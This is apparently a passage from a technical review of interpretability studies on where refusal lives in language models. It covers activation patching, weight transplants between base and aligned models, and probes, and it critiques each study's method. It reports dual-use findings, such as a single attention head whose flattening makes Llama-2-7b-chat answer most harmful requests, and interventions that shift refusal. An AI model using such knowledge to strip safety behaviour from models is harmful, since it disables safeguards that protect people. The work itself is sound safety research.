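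The SFT and Ra-SFT runs used 16,000 harmless prompts from the Alpaca dataset and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO needs a rejected answer for every prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues built a separate set of 11,179 prompts for it by matching against the original BeaverTails data. The training data was therefore only roughly the same for ORPO, although they describe it as fixed across objectives. A difference between ORPO and the other two could come from the data as well as the objective.

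### How they measured each component

To find out which components matter for refusal, Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching on 256 pairs of prompts, pasting one component's harmless output at a time into the harmful run. Let $L$ be the score of the most probable refusing token minus the score of the most probable complying token. The effect of the patch is

$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}$$

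Suppose $L$ is 6 on the harmful prompt and −4 on the harmless one. If the patch lowers $L$ from 6 to 3, it closes 30% of the gap, so $\Delta$ is +0.3 and the component's normal output was supporting refusal. If the patch instead raises $L$ to 9.3, $\Delta$ is −0.33 and the component's normal output was suppressing refusal.

Patching every head individually would be slow, so they narrowed the search in stages. They first patched the whole residual stream one layer at a time and kept the five layers with the largest effects. For the components in those layers they then used attribution patching, a quick estimate that multiplies the change in a component's output by the gradient of $L$:

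$$\alpha = (h_{\text{harmless}} - h_{\text{harmful}}) \cdot \nabla_{h} L$$

The estimate can have the wrong sign, so they used it only to choose five heads, and then actually patched those heads and the MLPs.

This procedure favours late layers. Near the output, the residual stream already contains nearly everything the next token depends on, so replacing it there has a large effect however the developer trained the model. Nguyen and colleagues also accept leaving out early layers, arguing that effects there would reflect notions of harm inherited from pretraining rather than the execution of a refusal. That argument assumes part of what a study of origins would need to test. The search would also miss most harmful detection heads, which lie mostly in early and middle layers, so the results apply only to the last steps of refusal.

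### A shared head in Llama that works against refusal

In the SFT version of Llama-3.1-8B, the component with the largest effect is head 25 in layer 30, at −0.33. Nguyen and colleagues report that head 25 has a negative effect under all three objectives, but that the effect is weaker under the other two than under SFT. They state the layer only for the SFT version, but they discuss the three figures as belonging to one head. The table lists these figures with the share of harmful requests each version answers on the StrongREJECT benchmark and the share of harmless but alarming-looking requests it refuses on the XSTest benchmark. Most of the StrongREJECT requests used here were wrapped in a jailbreak template.

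| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Effect of head 25 | Component with the largest effect | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −0.33 | Head 25, layer 30 | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Ra-SFT | −0.20 | MLP, layer 31 | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| ORPO | −0.15 | MLP, layer 29 | 1.2% | 34.4% |

The negative sign means that removing head 25's normal output makes refusal more likely, so it is not a safety head in Zhou and colleagues' sense. Nguyen and colleagues connect this result to Huang and colleagues' finding that safety depends on a small number of heads. The connection is loose, because refusal can't depend on a head that opposes it. Huang and colleagues' method could still pick out such a head, since its score ignores whether a head pushes towards refusal or away from it.

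The head's odd sign helps with the question of origin. Several training runs could independently turn the same convenient head into an ordinary safety head, but it is harder to see why three runs that all teach refusal would each create a head that works against it. A simpler explanation is that the head already had some effect in the base model, such as making the model more likely to continue with the topic of the request, and that no training run fully removed this effect. But the training data also included thousands of harmless requests that the SFT versions learned to answer, so fine-tuning could also have produced the push towards answering.

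The head's relative influence weakened from −0.33 to −0.15, but its output may not have changed. $\Delta$ is a share of the gap between the harmful and harmless runs, and a model that refuses more firmly may have a wider gap. In the example above, the gap was 10 and the head's push was worth 3.3. If ORPO widened the gap to 22 and left the head unchanged, the same push would give −0.15.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the shift away from this head may explain why ORPO and Ra-SFT let fewer harmful requests through. The over-refusal figures don't fit this explanation very well. If a strong head 25 made the SFT version generally reluctant to refuse, we would expect it to refuse the fewest harmless requests, but it refuses the most. The patching used harmful prompts, so the head may behave differently on harmless ones, but comparing three training runs that differ in many other ways can't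 isolate one head's contribution.

A direct test of steering the SFT model through head 25 was inconclusive. The model repeated a test question back even with the steering strength set to zero, which should change nothing, and at high strength it wrote "I" over and over. The zero-strength result suggests a problem with the intervention, so the test neither supports nor undermines the patching result.

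### Gemma and Qwen

The other two base models don't follow Llama's pattern. This table lists the component with the largest effect in each of the nine trained models. Nguyen and colleagues recomputed the ranking on 1,000 resamples of the prompt pairs. The number in brackets is the average rank correlation across those resamples, where 1 means the order never changed.

| Base model | SFT | Ra-SFT | ORPO |
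|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Head 25, layer 30 (0.75) | MLP, layer 31 (0.81) | MLP, layer 29 (0.63) |
| Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) | MLP, layer 40 (0.45) | MLP, layer 39 (0.93) | MLP, layer 38 (0.39) |
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | MLP, layer 32 (0.79) | MLP, layer 31 (0.90) | MLP, layer 32 (0.87) |

In both the SFT and ORPO versions of Gemma, every component tested supports refusal to a similar degree, with effects between +0.24 and +0.47. The strongest head is head 14 in layer 40 after SFT and head 12 in the same layer after ORPO, but this difference means little because the effects are so similar and the rankings so unstable.

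Refusal seems to need these components jointly, so that disturbing any one of them weakens it. Nguyen and colleagues call the arrangement redundant, which seems doubtful. If several components could each sustain refusal alone, replacing one should do little, but each replacement closes about a quarter of the gap or more, and the effects add up to far more than the whole gap.

 

The effects add up to far more than the whole gap. This suggests that refusal depends on several components together, so disturbing any one of them weakens it.

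Ra-SFT gives Gemma a different arrangement, in which the heads hardly matter (−0.09 to +0.08), the layer 37 MLP supports refusal (+0.25), and the layer 39 MLP opposes it (−0.44). In Qwen, MLPs matter more than heads under all three objectives. The layer 32 MLP ranks first after both SFT and ORPO. In the ORPO version, it reaches +0.48, while the strongest head reaches only +0.19.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the differences between Llama, Gemma and Qwen to architecture, but their design can't separate the effect of architecture from that of pretraining, because it includes only one base model per architecture and the three models learned from different data. The resampling varies the prompts but not the training, and nobody knows how much these rankings would change if the same SFT run started from a different random seed.

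### Location and influence

Nguyen and colleagues include the base checkpoints when they test behaviour and compare refusal directions, but they report component-level results, including head effects, only for the trained versions. Head 25's role in base Llama-3.1-8B is therefore unknown. Patching a base model is possible, but if the model treats harmful and harmless prompts almost alike, the denominator of $\Delta$ is close to zero and the results become erratic. The raw change in $L$ would be more reliable. Nguyen and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could score all three siblings and their base with one method, and use the other families to estimate how much agreement to expect by chance.

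The comparison of refusal directions does include the base models. In all three families, each objective moved the direction away from the base model's, and the three resulting directions also differed from one another. The SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than to the Ra-SFT direction. These measurements describe the whole model, so they don't show which heads changed. But a head's contribution to refusal depends on how its output lines up with the refusal direction, so a head could gain or lose influence without any change to its own weights.

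Huang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that training affects how much individual heads matter. They changed the training method to spread safety over more heads, and the resulting models depended less on a few of them. This suggests that the base model doesn't fully determine the set of safety heads, since a new training method could enlarge it.

The evidence that the base model determines where safety components are located is therefore moderate at best. It consists of an overlap of unstated size in one pair of sibling models, a head in Llama that opposes refusal, and an MLP that ranks first in two of Qwen's three versions. The evidence that later training determines how much influence each component has is stronger, because quite different components produce most of the effect in versions of Llama and Gemma that share a base model. A developer who knew only the base model might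 be able to guess some of the heads that would take part in refusal, but not how much the finished model would rely on them.

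## Does an aligned model still refuse with the base model's attention weights?

After their overlap comparison, Zhou and colleagues took an aligned model and replaced all its attention weights with the base model's, leaving its other weights unchanged. The resulting model was nearly as safe as the aligned one. They concluded that attention's contribution to safety comes mainly from pretraining.

The swap replaces about a third of all weights in a model the size of Llama-2-7b and undoes everything alignment training did to all 1,024 attention heads. Yet flattening just one head made Llama-2-7b-chat answer most harmful requests.

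These results are compatible because the two interventions remove different things. Suppose we write an aligned head's weights as

$$W_{\text{aligned}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the change that alignment training made. Flattening stops the head from choosing where to look, whether that ability came from $W_{\text{base}}$ or from $\Delta$. The swap removes only $\Delta$. If flattening breaks refusal and the swap doesn't, the model may need the head but not the changes that alignment training made to it.

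### A toy example

In this example with invented numbers, an attention head passes on a harm signal of 1 when a request is harmful, both before and after alignment training. A later MLP multiplies this signal by 0 in the base model and by 5 in the aligned model. The model refuses if the result is at least 3.

| Model | Signal from the head | MLP multiplies by | Result | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
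| Base | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Aligned | 1 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Aligned, with base attention | 1 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Base, with aligned attention | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Aligned, with the head flattened | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | No |

In this case, the head comes from pretraining, and alignment training added only the connection from harm to refusal. The aligned model still refuses with the base model's attention weights because it keeps that connection. Putting the aligned model's attention weights into the base model doesn't make it refuse, since nothing in the base model uses the head's signal.

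Real MLPs can do something like this multiplication. In Llama-style models, each MLP has three weight matrices:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The gate weights can therefore increase a neuron's contribution or reduce it to almost nothing.

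With other numbers, the model would still refuse after the swap even though training had changed the head. If training had strengthened the head's harm signal from 0.7 to 1, base attention would give 3.5, which is still enough to refuse. The model would refuse with any signal down to 0.6, so refusal alone wouldn't reveal that the swap had weakened the signal. The model would also refuse if the base head passed on no harm signal but a backup head supplied 0.7.

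### Moving aligned weights into a less safe model

Zong and colleagues instead took a model that answers harmful requests and replaced some of its weights with those of a related safety-trained model. One hybrid received the safety-trained model's query, key, value and output weights in every layer, and another received all of that model's MLP weights.

Zong and colleagues used two pairs of models. The first pair is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and RealSafe-R1-7B, a version of it that its developers trained on about 15,000 safety examples, a third of them jailbreak prompts. The second pair is Llama-3.1-8B and saferlhf_ultra_sft, a safety-tuned Llama model. For each benchmark, they kept up to 30 harmful prompts that the aligned model refused and the less safe model answered. The table shows the number of refusals out of 30.

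| Pair | Aligned weights moved | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe | Attention | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| | MLP | 19 | 17 | 27 |
| Llama | Attention | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| | MLP | 21 | 4 | 17 |

MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention weights on every benchmark. Zong and colleagues inspected all the answers by hand and counted only explicit rejections, so gibberish can't have inflated these figures.

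They then repeated the test on the RealSafe pair with 100 harmful prompts, chosen in the same way. The MLP hybrid refused 61 and the attention hybrid refused 8. Unwanted refusals also came mostly with the MLP weights. The MLP hybrid refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts picked to reveal over-refusal, and the attention hybrid refused 2.

This roughly matches the toy example's prediction for a model with aligned attention whose MLPs don't act on the attention's signal. But the MLP result gives less support to the idea that base attention is good enough.

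### Two routes to nearly the same hybrid

Putting aligned MLPs into the less safe model also tests how well refusal survives without aligned attention, because the attention weights still come from the less safe model. Zhou and colleagues built the same combination by putting base attention into an aligned model. The two methods differ only in the remaining weights, such as the token embeddings and normalisation weights, which come from the less safe model in the MLP transplant and from the aligned model in the attention transplant.

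For the 100 harmful prompts, the four combinations look like this:

| | Less safe MLPs | Aligned MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| **Less safe attention** | 0 refusals | 61 refusals |
| **Aligned attention** | 8 refusals | 100 refusals |

The 0 and the 100 follow from how Zong and colleagues chose the prompts. Aligned attention adds 8 refusals when the MLPs are less safe, but 39 when the MLPs are aligned. The embeddings and other remaining weights may account for some of the 39. So safety training's changes to attention seem to matter in this pair, but mostly in combination with its changes to the MLPs.

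The Llama pair is a more extreme case. On SGXSTest, the hybrid with aligned MLPs and less safe attention refused only 4 of the 30 prompts that the fully aligned model had refused. Training therefore changed the attention weights in a way that mattered for refusal, even though aligned attention alone restored no refusals.

The choice of prompts probably explains part of the difference between this result and that of a hybrid that was nearly as safe as the aligned model. Zong and colleagues left out every prompt that both models refuse, and a hybrid would probably refuse most of those too. Suppose a less safe model refuses 60 out of 100 ordinary harmful requests, and its aligned relative refuses all 100. A hybrid that keeps those 60 refusals and recovers 61% of the other 40 would refuse about 84, so it would look fairly safe on the full set but much less safe on the 40 that only the aligned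 model refuses.

The scoring may also have made the hybrid that Zhou and colleagues tested look safer than it was. They count very short or repetitive outputs as harmless, so a hybrid that produced repetitive text because its parts were mismatched could pass as safe. They do not report testing the hybrid's general ability.

The toy example allows for partial survival if some requests produce a stronger signal than others. Suppose a blatant request gives a signal of 1 in both versions of the head, while a subtle one gives 0.4 in the base version and 0.8 in the aligned version. A model with aligned MLPs and base attention would then refuse the blatant request (5) and answer the subtle one (2). The head's response would be inherited from pretraining for the blatant request and strengthened by fine-tuning for the subtle one.

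The results hint at this. AdvBench consists of direct harmful instructions, whereas SGXSTest pairs each harmful prompt with a similarly worded harmless one. With the less safe model's attention and the aligned model's MLPs, the RealSafe hybrid kept 27 refusals on AdvBench and 17 on SGXSTest, and the Llama hybrid kept 17 and 4. But TwinPrompt also uses closely matched prompts, and the Llama hybrid did better there than on AdvBench, so subtlety can't be the whole explanation.

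The small numbers in these tests are weak evidence. Zong and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, so the same model can answer a prompt once and refuse it the next time. In the test with 100 prompts, they also moved complete sets of five early, middle or late layers. Each of these three hybrids refused 8 prompts, as many as the attention hybrid. The unmodified model might also refuse about 8 on a second run, in which case aligned attention alone adds nothing, but Zong and colleagues don't report a second run.

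### MLPs also have more weights

The MLP transplants also moved far more weights than the attention transplants, which complicates the comparison. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has about 5.7 billion MLP weights and 0.8 billion attention weights, partly because its heads share key and value weights.

Zong and colleagues also moved the MLPs in blocks of four layers, and one such block happens to contain about 0.8 billion weights. This allows a comparison at nearly equal size for the RealSafe pair:

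| Aligned weights moved | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attention | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| One MLP block, average of seven | 3.6 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| One MLP block, best of seven | 7 | 3 | 10 |

At this size, attention restores about as many refusals as the MLPs. On the 100 prompts, attention restored 8 refusals and single MLP blocks restored between 4 and 13. The results are similar for the Llama pair, where all the attention weights together are about the size of two MLP blocks. Attention restored 5, 0 and 0 refusals on the three benchmarks, while the two MLP blocks that a step-by-step search picked for each benchmark restored 4, 1 and 2.

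The total still matters more than the amount per weight for working out where refusal comes from, because if most of what safety training added is in the MLPs, most of it isn't in the heads. But the results give little reason to think that an MLP weight is more important to refusal than an attention weight.

The effects of the parts also depend strongly on one another. In the Llama pair, moving the eight blocks one at a time restored a total of 3 refusals on TwinPrompt and 1 on AdvBench, while moving them together restored 21 and 17. A part that has no effect alone may therefore be essential in combination, and this applies to attention as well as to MLP blocks.

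Zong and colleagues emphasize the opposite effect more, where adding aligned weights reduces refusal. In the RealSafe pair, six blocks restored 24 refusals on TwinPrompt and all seven restored 19. On the larger set, the number fell only from 64 to 61, which could easily be sampling noise. The evidence that blocks reinforce one another is much stronger than the evidence that they interfere.

Their search also found that the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 were the best block to add first in all six combinations of model pair and benchmark. The evidence from the Llama pair is thin, since adding the block produced only 2, 0 and 1 refusals on the three benchmarks, and where it produced none, it was chosen by a tie-break based on other safe answers. The RealSafe results are firmer because the block also came first on the 100 prompts, with 13 refusals. These layers are well before the late layers where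 Chu and colleagues found most of their safety neurons. The earlier MLPs may amplify information about harm, which later components then turn into a refusal.

### The same comparison in Llama-2

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupled Alignment for Robust Plug-and-Play Adaptation*, copied a few layers' weights from aligned models into related models that answer harmful requests, aiming to restore safety using few resources. The donors include Llama-2-7b-chat and its 13B counterpart, and the recipients include the matching base models.

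They tested each hybrid on 128 AdvBench prompts and measured the share that received a refusal or another harmless answer. Their usual edit covers layers 3 to 7 in the 7B models and layers 5 to 12 in the 13B models, and the comparison below appears to use the same layers. The first two recipients are base models, and the other three are models that other developers had already fine-tuned.

| Recipient | Unmodified | Aligned attention | Aligned MLPs | Both |
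|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 37.2% | 28.1% | 31.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama-2-13b | 37.5% | 41.0% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| Chinese-Alpaca-2-7b | 82.0% | 83.2% | 93.0% | 95.1% |
| Chinese-Alpaca-2-13b | 70.3% | 79.9% | 88.3% | 92.6% |
| Redmond-Puffin-13B | 22.7% | 45.3% | 100% | 100% |

Aligned MLPs did better than aligned attention in all five models. The advantage is clear in Redmond-Puffin and Llama-2-13b, but in Llama-2-7b it is only about four prompts. As in the RealSafe and Llama pairs, the MLP edits changed more weights, though in Llama-2 the ratio is only about two to one.

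Llama-2-7b is an exception to Luo and colleagues' claim that replacing the MLPs consistently gives the largest improvement. Its score fell when it received either kind of weight alone and rose when it received both. This could be another case of parts that work only together, but its scores vary too much to tell. Elsewhere in the paper, the unmodified model scores 29.0% rather than 37.2%, and measured from that lower baseline, both drops would almost disappear. Its score also ranged from 8% to 88% across different system prompts. This variation is unfortunate because Llama-2-7b and its chat version are the obvious pair for checking the original swap.

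Even with both kinds of weight, Llama-2-7b scored far below Llama-2-7b-chat's 99.2%. Five layers evidently account for only a small part of the effect of alignment training on the chat model.

Luo and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text. Copying attention raised perplexity more than copying MLPs did in every model, even though attention has fewer weights. Copying both raised it from 4–8 to 12–21. Mixing attention weights from two checkpoints can therefore damage a model in ways a safety score alone wouldn't detect, which makes the missing check on the base-attention swap more important.

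When Luo and colleagues copied only the MLPs' gate weights, Llama-2-7b's score rose to 42.2%, higher than when they copied the complete MLPs. In the other four models, copying the gates alone also raised the score, but by less than copying the complete MLPs. These results fit the toy example quite well. Training could plausibly have used the gates to make existing signals contribute to refusal.

### Why surviving refusals don't settle the origin

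The transplants between less safe and aligned models are weaker evidence about pretraining than the label "base" suggests. RealSafe was made from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek had already post-trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning. When refusal survives with that model's attention weights, either pretraining or DeepSeek's post-training may have made those weights useful.

The Llama pair has a different problem, which is that its two models may differ by more than safety tuning. Featherless, a model-hosting company, lists the aligned model's parent as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (*skyai798/saferlhf_ultra_sft*, 2025), which Meta had already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Zong and colleagues also mention this parent, but they call the less safe model Llama-3.1-8B. If that is the pretrained model, the transplanted weights reflect both Meta's post-training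 and the later safety tuning, and the experiment can't separate learning to refuse from learning to behave as an assistant.

In the swap by Zhou and colleagues, the base model's attention heads read a residual stream that the aligned model's MLPs have altered. An early MLP could have learned to write a harm signal that a later head, with its old weights, carries to the last position. The head would then have a new function even though its own weights hadn't changed, and the swap would leave that function intact.

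There is less room for this in the first few layers. Head 26 in layer 2, the most important safety head in Llama-2-7b-chat, comes after at most two layers of MLPs. If the head still works in the aligned model with its base weights, it probably did something similar in the base model, though not necessarily to recognise harm.

But the swap replaces every head at once and measures only whether the hybrid refuses, so it doesn't show that head 26 still contributes to refusal. The hybrid might rely on different heads from the aligned model. Flattening head 26 in the hybrid would test this directly. If refusal collapsed there too, the base version of the head would have much the same function as the aligned version, unless flattening simply disrupts both models.

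A finer test would replace one head's weights at a time. Researchers have done this to study heads involved in sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), but neither Zhou and colleagues nor Zong and colleagues report doing it for safety heads. Until someone does, the swaps are mainly evidence against the idea that alignment training creates refusal by changing the attention weights alone. They don't show whether the heads already responded to harm before that training. Researchers can investigate that more directly by measuring what the base model's attention layers detect.

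## Do base models already recognise harm, and what does post-training add?

Weng and colleagues compared 18 pairs of base and aligned models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In the base models, the output of the attention layers already distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, and post-training didn't systematically improve this. But post-training strengthened the MLPs' push towards refusal words in all 18 pairs.

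These results suggest that models learn to recognise harm during pretraining and learn most of the connection between that recognition and refusal during post-training. The strength of this evidence depends on what the measures capture.

### Measuring recognition

The prompts come from JailbreakBench, which pairs 100 harmful requests with harmless ones of similar sentence structure. For each prompt, Weng and colleagues record the vector $u_\ell$ that the attention part of layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream at the last position before the answer. They do the same for the MLP. A linear probe turns each vector into a prediction between 0 (harmless) and 1 (harmful):

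$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sigma(w_\ell^{\top} u_\ell + b_\ell), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

They train a separate probe for each layer of each checkpoint, fitting the weights $w_\ell$ and the offset $b_\ell$ on 70 of the pairs and testing on the other 30. The test score is the AUC, the probability that the probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

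A component's output can score well even if it only repeats information that was already in the stream. Weng and colleagues therefore also measure how much each addition helps a probe that reads the whole stream. If attention adds $a_\ell$ to the stream $x_\ell$, the gain is

$$\delta_\ell = \mathrm{AUC}[x_\ell + a_\ell] - \mathrm{AUC}[x_\ell]$$

Averaged over layers, attention output had a higher AUC than MLP output in all 36 checkpoints, and the difference was largest in early layers. Attention also made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate in the residual stream, again mostly in early layers, while MLPs had almost no effect or made them slightly harder to separate. We would expect this pattern if attention brings the information about "bomb" to the last position and the MLPs there then process it. The pattern also fits Chu and colleagues' finding that most detection heads are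 in early and middle layers.

Neither attention nor MLP output became systematically better at separating the prompts after post-training. The gap between their AUCs widened, but mainly because the MLPs' AUC fell. However, if a probe already separates nearly all the prompts in a base model, its AUC can't rise much, and 60 test prompts are too few to detect a small change in any one model. The result is therefore stronger evidence that base models have the information needed to separate the prompts than that post-training leaves this information unchanged.

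### Measuring the push towards refusal

To measure what a state of the stream would lead the model to say, Weng and colleagues apply the model's final normalisation and output weights to it, as if the network ended there. This gives a score $z_v$ for every token $v$. They then compare a set $\mathcal{R}$ of eight refusing tokens, such as "I", "Sorry" and "cannot", with a set $\mathcal{C}$ of eight complying ones, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Step". The refusal evidence score of a state $h$ is

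$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}$$

which is the logarithm of how many times more probable the refusing tokens are than the complying ones. The refusal writing score (RWS) of an MLP is the change in this evidence when the MLP adds its output $m_\ell$ to the state $\tilde{x}_\ell$ that it receives:

$$\mathrm{RWS}_\ell = \mathrm{RES}(\tilde{x}_\ell + m_\ell) - \mathrm{RES}(\tilde{x}_\ell)$$

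Attention gets a score in the same way. A component that raised the evidence equally on all prompts would only make the model more reluctant in general, so the measure they use for comparisons is the gap between the average score on harmful prompts and the average on harmless ones:

$$\Delta\mathrm{RWS}_\ell = \overline{\mathrm{RWS}}_{\ell,\,\text{harmful}} - \overline{\mathrm{RWS}}_{\ell,\,\text{harmless}}$$

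For simplicity, suppose $\mathcal{R}$ contains only "I" and $\mathcal{C}$ only "Sure". On a harmful prompt, the scores before the MLP are 2 for "I" and 3 for "Sure", so the evidence is 2 − 3 = −1 and "Sure" is 2.7 times as probable as "I". The MLP changes the scores to 4.5 and 2.5, which raises the evidence to 2 and makes "I" 7.4 times as probable as "Sure". The writing score is the change in evidence, 2 − (−1) = 3. On a harmless prompt, the same MLP raises the evidence from −2 to −1.5, so the writing score is 0.5. The gap between the two writing scores is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.

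Each writing score is the evidence after an addition minus the evidence before it, so when we add up the scores for all the attention layers and MLPs, everything in between cancels:

$$\sum_\ell \left( \Delta\mathrm{RWS}^{\text{attention}}_\ell + \Delta\mathrm{RWS}^{\text{MLP}}_\ell \right) = \Delta\mathrm{RES}_{\text{final}} - \Delta\mathrm{RES}_{\text{start}}$$

$\Delta\mathrm{RES}$ is the difference in evidence between harmful and harmless prompts. In a chat, both prompts end with the same template token, so the starting difference is zero and the total equals the final difference. The final difference must be large in any model that starts its refusals with "I" and its answers with "Sure". Refusal training was therefore almost certain to raise the total, and the informative part of the result is how the total divides between attention and MLPs.

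In all 18 aligned models, the MLPs' net writing (the sum of their gaps over all layers) exceeded attention's. In the aligned version of Llama-3.1-8B, the MLPs contributed 12.32 and attention −0.05. In Qwen3-14B, the figures were 18.28 and −1.46.

| | Pairs in which net writing rose | Negative writing relative to positive, base → aligned | Specificity, base → aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs | 18 of 18 | 0.78 → 0.32 | 1.10 → 4.20 |
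| Attention | 12 of 18 | 1.66 → 1.20 | 0.77 → 1.63 |

The middle column compares layers that push against refusing harmful prompts with layers that push towards it. In attention, the opposing layers still outweigh the supporting ones after post-training. Specificity is a component's positive contribution to refusal words divided by the median for 16 random vocabularies of the same size, so a value of 1 means no preference for refusal words. Specificity rose in all 18 pairs for both attention and MLPs. In base models, MLPs barely favoured refusal words over random ones.

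Post-training also seemed to move the writing towards the end of the network. The last quarter of the layers contributed a median of 63.86% of the positive MLP writing in the aligned models, compared with 23.01% in the base models, which is close to the 25% that an even spread would give.

The writing score may understate attention's role. It applies output weights meant for the last layer to every intermediate state, so it misses a refusal signal that those weights can't yet translate into words. If a middle-layer head writes such a signal and a late MLP converts it, the score attributes the signal to the MLP. The refusal heads that Chu and colleagues identified could contribute to refusal in this way even if attention doesn't have a high writing score.

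### Giving both models the same prompt

In the main comparison, the prompt format and the measurement position also differed between base and aligned models, and position alone can have a large effect. In the aligned versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, Weng and colleagues compared the marker that opens the assistant's turn with the position just before the first visible word of the answer. With reasoning mode off, net MLP writing was higher at the later position by 2.6 to 20, depending on the model and the list of refusing words. Some of these differences are as large as those between base and aligned models, even though the weights were the same at both positions.

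They therefore repeated the comparison on six pairs of models, giving both models in each pair the same plain text and measuring at its last token. One pair, Gemma-4-12B, was not among the original 18.

| Model | Net MLP writing, base | Net MLP writing, aligned | Share in last quarter, base | Share in last quarter, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 6.2 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 | 14.7 | 72% | 79% |
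| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 | 1.1 | 33% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7 | 4.7 | 50% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 | 5.6 | 21% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.7 | 7.8 | 20% | 15% |

MLP writing is stronger in the aligned model in all six pairs, although the increase is small for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-2-9B. This looks like a real effect of post-training. The shift towards late layers appears in only two pairs, so the change from 23% to 64% seems to depend a good deal on the chat format.

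An aligned model may not behave normally without its chat template. With the plain prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's net MLP writing is only about half of what it is in a chat, so this control may understate what post-training added.

The choice of words matters less. Weng and colleagues tried four lists of refusing and complying words on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, including lists drawn from the models' own answers. MLP writing was higher in the aligned model in all 12 combinations of list and model, and exceeded attention writing in 11 of them.

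### Do the later MLPs use attention's signal?

Early attention could carry information about harm, and late MLPs could write refusals, without one depending on the other. Weng and colleagues tested the connection in aligned models by combining two interventions. They ran a harmful prompt, saved the attention outputs from a few selected layers, and pasted them into the run on the matching harmless prompt. This usually raised the final refusal evidence. They then pasted the same outputs again, but reset the MLPs in a few later layers to the outputs they had produced in the untouched harmless run. The share of the effect that the reset removed is

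$$\frac{S_{\text{pasted}} - S_{\text{pasted, MLPs reset}}}{S_{\text{pasted}} - S_{\text{untouched}}}$$

where $S$ is the final refusal evidence. If pasting raises $S$ from −4 to 2 and the reset brings it back to −2, the reset has removed 4 of the 6 points, or 67%.

They also let the models write full answers and had another model judge them. The last three columns give the number of refusals on 100 harmless prompts, with reasoning mode off:

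| Aligned model | Effect removed by resetting MLPs | Untouched | Attention pasted | Attention pasted, MLPs reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 82% | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19% | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In three of the four models, attention output from a harmful prompt was enough to make the model refuse some harmless requests, and most of that effect passed through later MLPs. The interventions had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B's answers. They also changed few answers when Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B reasoned before answering.

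Pasting in the other direction, from harmless to harmful, had a weaker effect on behaviour. It raised the number of harmful requests answered from 8 to 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 7 to 16 in Qwen3-8B and from 4 to 22 in Gemma-4-12B. Chu and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they patched detection heads.

Weng and colleagues used 50 new pairs of prompts to test whether resetting any late part of the network would undo an upstream change. Resetting MLPs removed between 27% and 83% of the effect across Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B. Resetting attention in the same layers removed at most 19%, and in two of the models it made the effect larger. Which MLPs were reset mattered less than whether MLPs or attention were reset. In Qwen3-8B, a random set of later MLPs removed 30% of the effect, compared with 65% for the selected set, but in Gemma-4-12B the random set removed 74% and the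 selected set 82%.

This makes the link from attention to MLPs in aligned models fairly convincing. It doesn't show whether post-training created the link, because the same test wasn't run on the base models. The evidence that the link is largely learned in post-training is the weak writing in the base models.

### How much does a probe prove?

A probe can find information in a base model that the model never uses, and it can succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to distinguish the harmful prompts of one dataset from the harmless prompts of another. On new prompts from the same two datasets, the probes were about 99% accurate for both base and aligned models. On harmful prompts from AdvBench, they correctly classified only 33–47% in the base models and 34–43% in the aligned ones.

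Wang and colleagues also replaced the harmful content of requests with something innocent, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes on aligned models still classed between 63% and 92% of these requests as harmful, apparently because they had learned the phrasing typical of harmful datasets. But the aligned models classified prompts correctly at least 96% of the time when asked directly, so the probes had missed a distinction that the models could make.

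*How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (Zhou, Yu et al., June 2024) was an early statement of the view that models learn to recognise harm in pretraining and that alignment connects this recognition to refusal. It reported that simple classifiers could separate harmful from normal prompts with over 95% accuracy after the first few layers, in both base and aligned models. But the harmful prompts came from existing benchmarks, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones, so here too the classifiers could have relied on differences in style.

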